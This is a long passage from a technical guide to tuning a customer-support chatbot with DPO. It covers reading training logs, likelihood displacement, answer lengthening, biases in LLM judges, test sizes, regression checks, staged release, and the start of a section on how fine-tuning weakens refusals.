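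| Quantity | What it measures | First update | Later in a healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average DPO loss | 0.693 | Falls, then levels off |
| Chosen reward | Beta times the change in the chosen answer's log-probability | 0 | Close to zero |
| Rejected reward | The same for the rejected answer | 0 | Clearly negative |
| Margin | Chosen reward minus rejected reward | 0 | Rises, then levels off |
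| Accuracy | Share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward | 0 to about 0.5 | About 0.65 to 0.85 |
| Log-probabilities | How likely the policy is to write each answer | Depends on the text | Rejected falls faster than chosen |
| Entropy | How evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens | Depends on the model | Changes gradually |
| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient before any clipping | Above zero | No sudden spikes |

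The DPO loss starts at 0.693 because the policy and the reference model are identical. TRL averages the loss between log entries, so the first printed value may be slightly lower. A clearly different value usually means the two models differ, perhaps because dropout is on or the script loaded the wrong reference model. Other losses start at different values, such as 25 for IPO with a beta of 0.1, and adding an SFT term to DPO raises the starting total.

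Accuracy means little at the first update, when every pair is a tie. TRL counts a pair as correct only if the chosen answer scores higher, so exact ties give 0 and small rounding differences can bring the figure near 0.5.

Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* shows a sample log from update 50, about 8 percent of the way through a run. The loss is 0.684, the accuracy 0.57, the chosen reward 0.054 and the rejected reward 0.032. Random guessing would match or beat that accuracy on the entry's 255 pairs about one time in 60. The model has barely changed, which is normal this early in a run but would be a bad sign at the end.

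The sample also appears to contain an error. The two rewards differ by 0.021, but the printed margin is 0.002, as if the program had multiplied by beta twice. Anyone comparing margins from different tools should calculate them from the rewards.

### Why a rising margin can accompany worse answers

In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle simulated customer-service calls, using 161 preference pairs drawn from the model's own successes and failures. The table shows three of the 16 combinations of settings Tang tried.

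| Updates | Learning rate | Beta | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5e-6 | 0.20 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Best overall score |
| 150 | 5e-6 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 150 | 8e-6 | 0.15 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Severe losses on airline and retail calls |

Choosing by margin or accuracy would have selected the worst of the three models. The most useful warning was a negative chosen reward, which means the model had become less likely to take actions known to be correct. Tang used one model and tested it on the same set of tasks that supplied the training pairs, so the exact cutoff at zero may not hold elsewhere.

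The logged figures were also poor indicators of quality in larger experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta. Under DPO, neither the accuracy nor the loss was closely related to how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries.

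In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots. When they trained the smaller model with DPO on UltraFeedback, its results could get worse after about 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through the data, while the gap between chosen and rejected answers was still large.

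### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen answers become less likely, as the worked example of one pair showed. Most teams will see some of this likelihood displacement. In an extreme case from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a small GPT-2 model trained on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected answers fell from −259 to −437. The gap grew from 12 to 129, so the margin looked excellent throughout. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found displacement on held-out pairs, which the model had not trained on.

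Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where the lost probability goes by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case.

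A toy example with invented numbers shows how "Yes" can gain from a comparison between "No" and "Never". A language model stores a vector for each token and gives a token a higher score the better its vector lines up with the model's internal state. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for meaning (negative to positive) and one for how common the word is as a short reply. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). A DPO update shifts the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 1). The scores then change by

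No: −1 + 1 = 0

Never: −2 + 0 = −2

Yes: 1 + 1 = 2

"Never" is more negative than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes". If the model starts at 85 percent "No", 10 percent "Yes" and 5 percent "Never", it ends at about 53 percent "No", 46 percent "Yes" and less than 1 percent "Never".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. It uses the hidden states, the vectors a model computes before predicting each token. If H<sub>c</sub> is the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and H<sub>r</sub> the sum over the rejected one, then

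CHES = H<sub>c</sub> · H<sub>r</sub> − ‖H<sub>c</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in the groups with the lowest scores. Similarity in wording, measured by edit distance, did not predict displacement.

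### Other explanations, and when displacement matters

Other researchers emphasise how DPO pushes rejected answers down. When an update lowers the score of a rejected token, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If the most likely next token has a probability of 90 percent and the token from the chosen answer has 5 percent, the most likely token's score rises 18 times as much. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured it on a 410-million-parameter model, where the log-likelihood of the chosen answers fell by 11.9 and that of the rejected answers by 26.4, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9. The paper proposes weakening the push on rejected answers that are already very unlikely.

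Other explanations are more theoretical. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes displacement to the implicit reward not being normalized, so that DPO doesn't fully account for answers outside the dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) links it to the type of penalty used to keep the policy close to the reference model. These explanations can all be partly right, since similarity helps identify the risky pairs and squeezing describes what happens to the probability that training removes.

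Some displacement may be necessary. If the reference model went through SFT on the chosen answers, those answers resemble its own output, so any model that moves away from it will, on average, give them a lower probability. In the summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates rose at first as the chosen answers became less likely, then fell once the probability of those answers had dropped past a certain point. This argument is weaker for a team whose chosen answers come from support staff, because the starting model would rarely have written them.

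Razin and colleagues also think that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training. Many replies to a customer with broken headphones are equally good, so it matters little if probability moves from one to another. It matters more in mathematics, where few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO tended to worsen models' mathematics and reasoning. Displacement can also make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests.

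Shi and colleagues suggest two signs that the chosen answers' probability has dropped too far, both based on the ten most likely tokens at each position. The first is that the entropy over those tokens rises and then starts to fall. It should rise at first, as the alternatives become nearly as likely as the chosen tokens, but if it then falls, the alternatives have probably become more likely. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random and can cause a model to switch languages mid-answer. TRL's entropy covers the whole vocabulary, so it is only a rough substitute for these measurements.

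### Remedies for displacement

The simplest change to the loss is an extra SFT term, which rewards the policy directly for making the chosen answer likely:

L = L<sub>DPO</sub> − λ log π(y<sub>c</sub> | x)

In TRL, the user adds an SFT term to the DPO loss by listing "sigmoid" and "sft" as the loss types and giving each a weight. Shi and colleagues note that Meta used such a term for Llama 3.1 and Nvidia for Nemotron. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a run with an SFT term in which the chosen reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 while the rejected reward fell to −14.2.

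A stable chosen reward doesn't guarantee better answers. Shi and colleagues found that models that kept the chosen answers very likely were generally better at recalling facts, but that a slightly lower likelihood made answers more varied and helped with new prompts. A small weight, such as 0.1, is therefore a sensible first try. A related loss, DPOP, adds a penalty intended to keep the chosen answer at least as likely as under the reference model.

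The other approach is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar. In a test on refusals, Razin and colleagues got better results by keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores than by adding an SFT term to the full dataset. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well. A team with 2,000 pairs would have too few left if it discarded 1,700 of them, but it can drop the most similar ones. Tang removed pairs of near-duplicate actions, using a cutoff of 0.80 on a text-similarity scale from 0 to 1.

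*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) disputes the need to discard difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them but handles them differently during training. MixDPO beat both DPOP and DPO with an SFT term in training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback.

This disagreement affects pairs in which a worker has edited the bot's reply, because the chosen and rejected answers share most of their words. Such pairs can still be useful, since similar wording alone did not predict displacement. But a team that relies on them should watch the chosen reward closely. An SFT term suits these pairs well because it trains the model directly on the corrected wording.

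### Answers that keep getting longer

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) showed that DPO amplifies a preference for long answers in its training data. The model's answers grew longer throughout training, but its win rate stopped improving beyond a certain point. Rafailov and colleagues later found that length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models, so answer length is a particular concern for a team tuning a small model.

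TRL's standard log counts only the tokens in the training text, not the length of the answers the model writes. To track answer length, the team has to generate answers at each checkpoint and count the words. If the average rises from 60 to 110 words and the extra text is mostly pleasantries, the model is probably learning to write longer answers rather than better ones.

The first remedy is to balance the data so that the chosen answer is longer in about half the pairs. If that removes too many pairs, the team can change the loss, for example to length-normalized DPO, which *Limite 1B* (2026) uses with a beta of 5. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits length normalization with shorter answers and more stable training. However, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding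 it to its own variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Normalization effectively lowers beta, so part of that drop may come from a beta that no longer suited the loss.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces a different correction, LD-DPO, which made answers 10 to 40 percent shorter and improved benchmark results. Over-training can still occur with a length correction. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with Park's length penalty, its quality still declined as it moved further from the reference model.

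Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, treat length as a bias of the people who label the data. Their loss adds a number *b* to the margin:

L = −log σ(margin + *b*)

If only the chosen answer is long, *b* equals a bias θ that the software estimates during training. If only the rejected answer is long, *b* is −θ, and otherwise it is zero. When θ is 1 and the margin is still 0, a pair has a weight of 0.27 in the gradient if the long answer was chosen and 0.73 if the short one was, instead of the usual 0.5. The model therefore learns more from labels that go against the bias. On a dataset labelled by 227 people, this removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

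The same researchers prove that it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether a preference for long answers comes from a shared bias or from a real need for them. So the shop has to decide how long its replies should be, and can then check the trained bot against that standard.

### Collapse into counting or repetition

A model that drifts too far can stop producing sensible text. Zhang and colleagues, who created the Community Alignment dataset, saw this when they tuned Llama 3.3 70B to favour answers that emphasise individual autonomy. With a beta of 0.05, the model ended its answers by counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) or repeating itself over and over. They raised beta to 0.2 for that model and kept 0.05 for their other DPO runs.

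A beta of 0.05 is not especially low, and Mahadik and colleagues got their best Qwen results with 0.01. But Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 2e-5, a hundred times the rate in Tulu 3's recipe for a model of the same size. A team that copies that rate will need a higher beta to compensate, and lowering the rate first may work better.

Squeezing is a plausible cause of the repetition. If training concentrates probability on whatever was already most likely, the model is less likely to leave a predictable sequence, and each repetition makes the next one more likely. The margin may keep rising because DPO doesn't evaluate the text the model generates. The share of sampled answers that reach the length limit is a useful warning sign.

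Collapse and missing end tokens can both cause answers that don't stop. With missing end tokens, the problem usually appears from an early checkpoint, and the extra text is often fluent. Collapse tends to appear later and get worse.

### Overfitting after the first epoch

When a second epoch begins, the model trains on the same pairs again. Training accuracy often jumps at that point, while held-out accuracy stays flat and held-out loss starts to rise. The model is then memorising particular answers. Zhang and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each epoch of DPO and chose the one with the lowest held-out loss, which was generally the first.

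Answers can get worse well before that. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with a low beta performed best within the first quarter of an epoch. Tang's best model, however, had trained for 100 updates of at least 8 pairs each, or about five passes through its tiny dataset. So the number of epochs alone is a poor limit on training, and a team should save several checkpoints within the first epoch. TRL saves a checkpoint every 500 updates by default, so it would save none partway through a run of 480 updates.

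### Runs that change nothing

A learning rate that is too low leaves the model almost unchanged. In the log, the loss stays near 0.69, both rewards stay near zero and accuracy barely exceeds 0.5. The most common cause is probably using a full fine-tuning rate for LoRA, and the remedy is to raise the rate about tenfold. Rounding in 16-bit weights, or prompts so long that truncation removes both answers, can produce much the same log.

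A loss that stays near 0.69 can mean the model has barely changed, but with length-normalized DPO and a beta of 0.1, the loss stays there even when the model has changed substantially. A more direct check is to compare the starting and tuned models' answers to the same prompts at a temperature of zero, where each model always picks its most likely token. If nearly all the answers match word for word, the run changed the model very little.

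To check whether the learning rate is too low or the code has a fault, the team can train on 50 pairs for a few hundred updates at a higher rate. If the code works, the model should memorise the pairs and the loss should fall close to zero. If the loss stays higher, the parameters meant to be trained may be frozen, or the two answers in each pair may be identical.

### From symptom to first remedy

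| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loss is clearly not 0.693 at the first update | Policy and reference model differ | Check the reference model, adapters and dropout |
| Loss stays near 0.69 and answers don't change | Learning rate too low | Raise it three to ten times |
| Chosen reward keeps falling and answers get worse | Likelihood displacement | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then add a small SFT term |
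| Answers keep getting longer | Chosen answers are usually longer | Balance the lengths in the data |
| Counting or repetition late in the run | Policy has drifted too far | Lower the learning rate or raise beta |
| Answers don't stop, even at the first checkpoint | Missing end token | Inspect the tokenized examples |
| Mixed languages or random words | Probability spread over unlikely tokens | Use an earlier checkpoint and raise beta |
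| Training accuracy jumps at the second epoch but held-out accuracy doesn't | Memorisation | Stop after one epoch |
| Good log, but answers resemble the rejected ones | Swapped columns | Read ten pairs as the trainer receives them |
| Good log, but the live bot is worse | Different prompts in training and use | Compare the exact text of both |

The last problem affected Tang's first attempt. The training pairs lacked the planning instructions that the model received in use, and the model's average score fell from 0.349 to 0.296. After Tang added those instructions and filtered out pairs with misleading labels, DPO improved the score.

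### Reading 20 fixed prompts

Many of these failures are obvious to someone who reads the model's answers. Before training, the team should choose 20 prompts that are not in its preference pairs. For the shop, these might be ten ordinary customer questions, three vague messages, three requests the bot should decline, two that sound risky but are fine to answer, and two unrelated questions, such as a sum and a short translation.

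1. Save about ten checkpoints, spaced evenly through the run.
2. At each one, generate answers with the live bot's exact system prompt and template. Use a temperature of zero so that differences come from training, and a generous length limit so that loops are visible.
3. Place each answer beside the starting model's answer to the same prompt. Record its length and whether it stopped by itself.
4. Note any new habit that appears in three or more answers, such as an apology in the first sentence.
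5. If the answers get worse at two checkpoints in a row, stop the run and go back to the last good one.

Reading all ten sets of 20 answers takes about 50 minutes at 15 seconds an answer. Twenty prompts have a 96 percent chance of exposing a fault that affects 15 percent of answers, but only a 33 percent chance of exposing one that affects 2 percent, so the finished model still needs a larger test.

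## Testing the tuned chatbot against its starting model

A tuned model is worth releasing only if it answers customers better than the starting model does. Held-out loss is a poor measure of this, so the team has to compare the two models' answers.

### Questions set aside before training

The best test questions are real customer messages that the team sets aside before building any preference pairs. The team should split the messages by customer, because one person may ask the same thing several times. The test set should also include some messages from the most recent weeks.

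The team needs two sets of test questions, one for choosing settings and checkpoints and another used only once, for the final comparison. Reusing one set would inflate the result. If nine models each answered 400 questions against an equally good opponent, the luckiest would win about 54 percent of its comparisons.

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) mistakenly tests its tuned model on too narrow a set of questions. Its sample code tunes GPT-4.1 mini to write like a cheerful support agent, using 500 questions generated from ten originals, and keeps the last 50 for testing. The code never shuffles the questions, so 49 of those 50 are variations on a single question about faster shipping. The tuned model's average friendliness score rose by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the test barely covers broken products or refunds.

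### Choosing a fair opponent

The comparison was also unfair to the untouched model, which received only the instruction "You are a customer-support assistant." OpenAI had produced the chosen answers by telling the same model to be exceptionally energetic and friendly. Adding that instruction to the prompt might have achieved as much as the training run.

The main test should compare the tuned model with the starting model, and the starting model should have the best prompt the team can write, including a few sample replies if they help. The tuned model can have a shorter prompt if the team plans to use one. Both models need the same retrieved policy text and the same limit on answer length.

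Comparing the tuned chatbot with a second model, trained with SFT only, shows whether the preference stage added anything. A team that ran SFT before DPO already has this checkpoint, and a team that started from a finished chat model can make one by running SFT on the chosen answers. In one such comparison, Pan and colleagues found that DPO led by less than two points.

A place on a public leaderboard can't replace these comparisons, because most of the score reflects the original developer's work. Scores also depend on the judge and its instructions. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) present software that runs several chat benchmarks with any judge, and warn that its scores are not comparable with those on the published leaderboards.

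### Using a language model as the judge

1. Generate an answer to each question from both models, with the settings the live bot will use.
2. Give the judge the conversation, the relevant policy and the shop's written standard, followed by the two answers, labelled A and B. Let it declare them equal.
3. Ask for a verdict on each criterion, such as solving the problem, following the policy and tone, before the overall verdict.
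4. Repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. Count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie, worth half a win to each model.
5. Repeat everything with a judge from a different model family.
6. Calculate the win rate again using only pairs of similar length.

Each of these steps guards against a bias that researchers have measured. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. When the judges had to name a winner, they picked the same position even after the summaries were swapped for 24 to 53 percent of the pairs, depending on the judge and prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could change which position they favoured. Allowing ties and judging each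 criterion separately cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent.

The summaries in that experiment were very similar, so position may matter less when one answer is clearly better. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, also found a preference for the first position under every criterion and in every language. In English, judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders 18.9 percent of the time, and whichever came second in both orders 2.2 percent of the time.

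Length had a large effect too. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74 percent of decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. After the researchers capped the length of all summaries, the figure fell to 57 percent. Some of the advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can contain more information. *PRIMEAPE* gives clearer evidence of bias. When people rated two answers as equal but the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7 percent of the time.

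It helps to report a separate win rate for pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than about 10 percent. If the tuned bot wins 60 percent of all comparisons but only half of these, the judge is probably favoring longer answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests cutting answers to a fixed length before judging them, but that would penalize a support reply that ends with the refund instructions.

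Judges can also favour their own writing. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other judges had scored as almost equal. They measured how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. The difference was 31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat and −23 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to prefer other models' answers. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured those of other models. Making the judge choose a winner on each of five criteria reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

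Self-preference matters less when both answers come from versions of the same model, because any resemblance to the judge's own writing helps both. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) gives this reason for having GPT-5.1 judge its own answers, but also rechecks 50 questions with a Claude model. The argument fails if the judge, or a closely related model, wrote or labelled the preference pairs, as GPT-4 did for Zephyr. At least one judge should therefore have had no part in making the data. Even two unrelated judges can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

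### Checking the judge against people

Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges' choices with people's votes on LMArena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Seven current models scored 0.11 to 0.17 as judges. The researchers scored only 0.2 when they relabelled 200 comparisons themselves, so much of the disagreement probably reflects differences in taste. The judges did better at ranking the 20 models overall, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.78.

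Asking more questions averages out a judge's random errors but not a consistent bias. Suppose people prefer the tuned bot and its starting model equally often. A judge that agrees with people on 90 percent of pairs, but makes all its mistakes in favour of the tuned bot, will give that bot a 60 percent win rate, which over 1,000 questions looks like overwhelming evidence that it is better.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows that this danger is real. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when judge and people agreed "almost perfectly". The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the test questions and use it to correct the judge:

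corrected win rate = judge's rate on all questions + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge prefers the tuned bot in 58 percent of 1,000 comparisons. Staff also labelled 200 of these, and on that sample the judge prefers the tuned bot 59 percent of the time and the staff 53 percent. The judge's figure is 6 points higher than the staff's, so the corrected win rate is 58 − 6 = 52 percent. If the judge and the staff disagreed on 15 percent of the sample, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the apparent win is inconclusive. The staff's 200 labels alone would have a margin of about 7 points, so the judge adds only a little precision.

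Arawjo has released evalstats, a free program that makes such corrections. It needs at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. For an even choice between two answers, those limits mean the judge agrees with people about 82 and 72 percent of the time. The judges in the LMArena comparison fell well short of both. A judge may do better with a shop's written standard, but the team has to measure this. If agreement remains low, the team should have people compare the answers instead.

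### How many questions are enough

If the tuned model wins a share *p* of *n* independent comparisons, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Near a 50 percent win rate, this gives:

| Questions | Margin of error | Lowest win rate that clearly beats 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 60 percent |
| 400 | 5 points | 55 percent |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 53 percent |

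Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Judging the same 100 questions in both orders or with a second judge does not turn them into 200 independent questions.

A test can also miss a real improvement by chance. If the tuned model's true win rate is 55 percent, a test with 400 questions will miss the improvement about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 780 questions. If the true win rate is 60 percent, about 200 questions give the same 80 percent chance. *SFT-TA* (2025) aimed for a 95 percent chance of detection and concluded that 100 pairs would reliably detect only win rates of about 70 percent or higher.

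For tests that a model either passes or fails, the team should compare results question by question. Suppose the starting model passes 320 of 400 questions and the tuned model passes 336. If each model had answered a different set of questions, the difference could easily be chance. But suppose both answered the same 400, and the tuned model passed 30 that the starting model failed and failed 14 that the starting model passed. Under McNemar's test, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 percent of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) used this test to check a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference. On three pairs of real models, tests of the size given by the formula detected the difference 80 to 83 percent of the time, against a target of 80 percent.

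### What the older chat benchmarks can still show

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are still useful for checking whether a training run has changed a model's general chat ability. Their original judges were mostly GPT-4 models that OpenAI has been retiring, so old scores are getting harder to reproduce. A team can avoid this problem by using the same current judge to score both its starting model and its tuned model.

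Lushtaku and colleagues tested chatbot benchmarks on open models, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard clearly separated Qwen3.5 models ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. MT-Bench did not, and with only 80 two-turn conversations, its margin of error for Olmo 3 7B was about 7 points. The newer version of Arena-Hard uses stronger opponents, and several small models won only 1 to 4 percent of comparisons, which leaves little room to detect a decline. All the benchmark questions are public, so they may have entered a model's training data.

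Developers now combine narrower tests with private comparisons. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) includes tests of tool use, following precise instructions and handling questions with false premises, along with JetBrains' own comparison with an older Qwen model. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes tests of a company's self-hosted model on in-house sets for instruction following and tool use, and on Arena-Hard 2 and MultiChallenge, which covers longer conversations.

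Another approach is to estimate a model's LMArena rating by having a judge compare its answers with those already collected there. Lushtaku and colleagues found that these estimates were off by an average of 54 Elo points. A true gap of 54 points corresponds to a 58 percent win rate, so the method is too coarse for most comparisons between a tuned model and its starting model.

### Regression tests

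Regression tests check whether training has damaged something that worked before. The table shows how DPO changed two models in the Olmo 3 family, using scores from *Olmo 3*.

| Test | 7B after SFT | 7B after DPO | 32B after SFT | 32B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 48.9 | 49.6 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
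| MATH (mathematics) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 74.4 | 86.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 69.7 |

Scores for knowledge, instruction following and tool use changed by less than 3 points, while chat scores rose by more than 20. The large gains in mathematics probably come partly from the thousands of mathematics questions in the preference data, which a shop's dataset wouldn't contain. When Djuhera and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each of their five datasets, its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, also changed little, by at most half a point, although its TruthfulQA score rose by up to 7 points.

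In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models on 28 benchmarks after further training on legal or medical data. Under matched training conditions, DPO lowered scores by roughly 2.5 percent on average and SFT by 12.7 percent. Some of the losses from DPO were larger, including about 9 percent in performance across languages for some models and 5.3 percent in tool use for the Qwen models. A shop with customers in several languages should therefore test its chatbot in each language, even if all its preference pairs are in English.

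An average score can hide large losses on individual tests. In *OLMoE* (2024), DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's AlpacaEval win rate from 70.9 to 83.5 percent, but the model's scores fell from 25 to 9 on school mathematics and from 35.7 to 16.6 on a set of reasoning problems. Its average over all the tests fell only from 49.3 to 49.1.

If software reads the bot's output, the bot needs a separate test of whether it still follows the required format. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports results for a model told to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The model complied 99 percent of the time before tuning, 70 percent after SFT and 10 percent after DPO, which had encouraged longer answers. A shop's order system could fail if the bot began adding a friendly sentence before each command.

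The effect of tuning on tool use can depend on the size of the model. In *FinTrace* (2026), which tests financial tasks, DPO lowered a score for choosing the right tools from 0.58 to 0.56 at 8 billion parameters but raised it from 0.60 to 0.64 at 32 billion. Tang's customer-service model took all the right actions in 46 percent of retail calls, up from 41 percent.

Long conversations are easy to neglect because most preference pairs cover a single reply. The shop can write 30 test scenarios in which the customer gives an order number at the start and refers to it eight messages later. The tuned model should write every reply, with a person or another model playing the customer. Replaying old transcripts would hide errors that build up over a conversation, because the previous bot wrote the earlier replies.

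The team should decide before the test how large a loss it will accept on each ability. It also needs to test responses to harmful requests separately, since refusals can weaken even when all these scores remain stable.

### Loss of variety

Preference training can make a model's answers to the same question more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Instruct model lost 38 percent of the base model's variety by the end of SFT, a further 23 percent during DPO and 5 percent during reinforcement learning. The Think model lost 62 percent during SFT, which used data from only two teacher models, and 4 percent during DPO.

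By another measure, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 different answers, and the finished models' 16 amounted to about 1.8. Counting distinct words would not have revealed this drop, because vocabulary stayed as varied or became more varied. Some of the drop came from removing wrong answers, which is desirable. For creative writing, the finished models beat the base model in over 97 percent of comparisons, even though their stories had become more alike.

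*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found a smaller effect in Zephyr. Out of ten answers to each of 200 questions, an average of 9.3 were distinct for the base model, 8.6 after SFT and 8.0 after DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning can bring variety back towards that of the training data.

A support bot should give every customer the same returns policy, so some loss of variety is welcome. Less variety is a problem if the bot repeats the same explanation to someone who didn't understand it, or opens every reply with the same apology. It also makes it harder to collect useful new preference pairs from the model's own answers. The team can have each model answer each of 50 questions ten times, at the live bot's temperature, and count how many answers differ meaningfully.

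### A small blind comparison by people

The staff labels used to correct the judge can also serve as a human test. Two reviewers each compare the models' answers to the same 200 randomly chosen questions, with the models' names hidden and the order of the two answers shuffled for each question. They can choose "no difference" and should give a short reason for each choice. At a minute per comparison, this takes each reviewer a little over three hours.

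At least one reviewer should have had no part in labelling the preference pairs, because the bot has been trained to suit the people who did. Reviewers may also recognise the tuned bot by its style. Afterwards, they should read the answers on which the two LLM judges disagreed, but keep those results separate, since those answers are not a random sample.

Reviewers can check whether the chatbot's promises follow the shop's policy, but only customers can show whether its explanations helped them. Mahadik and colleagues recommend human assessment before important releases when automated judges rank models differently. Human assessment also makes sense when the judges agree, because they may share a bias.

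### Releasing the model in stages

The tuned bot can first run in the background, writing replies that staff read but customers don't see. The shop can then give it to 5 percent of customers, chosen at random, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Each customer should stay with one version so that the bot doesn't change its manner halfway through a conversation.

Customers may give a thumbs-up to false promises, so the shop should also track repeat contacts, transfers to staff and refunds promised against its policy. Small improvements will be hard to detect. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in repeat contacts from 20 to 18 percent requires about 6,000 customers on each version. The early stages are therefore mainly useful for finding serious faults. Even if staff read 300 conversations and find no false promises, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent.

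The shop must be able to switch back to the original model before any customer uses the tuned chatbot. It should save the old weights, system prompt, chat template and retrieval settings together, because an old model may work badly with a new prompt. If the tuned model is a LoRA adapter, the server can keep the original weights loaded and switch the adapter off. The team should practise the switch once and agree in advance what will trigger it, such as a single invented refund policy or a 20 percent rise in transfers to staff.

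## How tuning weakens refusals, and what restores them

Most chat models decline requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud or violence, because their makers trained them to. Further training can partly undo this, even when the new data is harmless. The usual measure is harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. A shop that tunes its bot only on refund conversations still needs to measure it, because some customers will ask about other things.

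### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought the problem to wide attention in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They ran SFT on Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using either of two public sets of everyday instructions and answers, Alpaca or Dolly. After one pass through the data, they gave the models 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Training on Alpaca raised the share of answers scored 5 from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly did slightly less damage.

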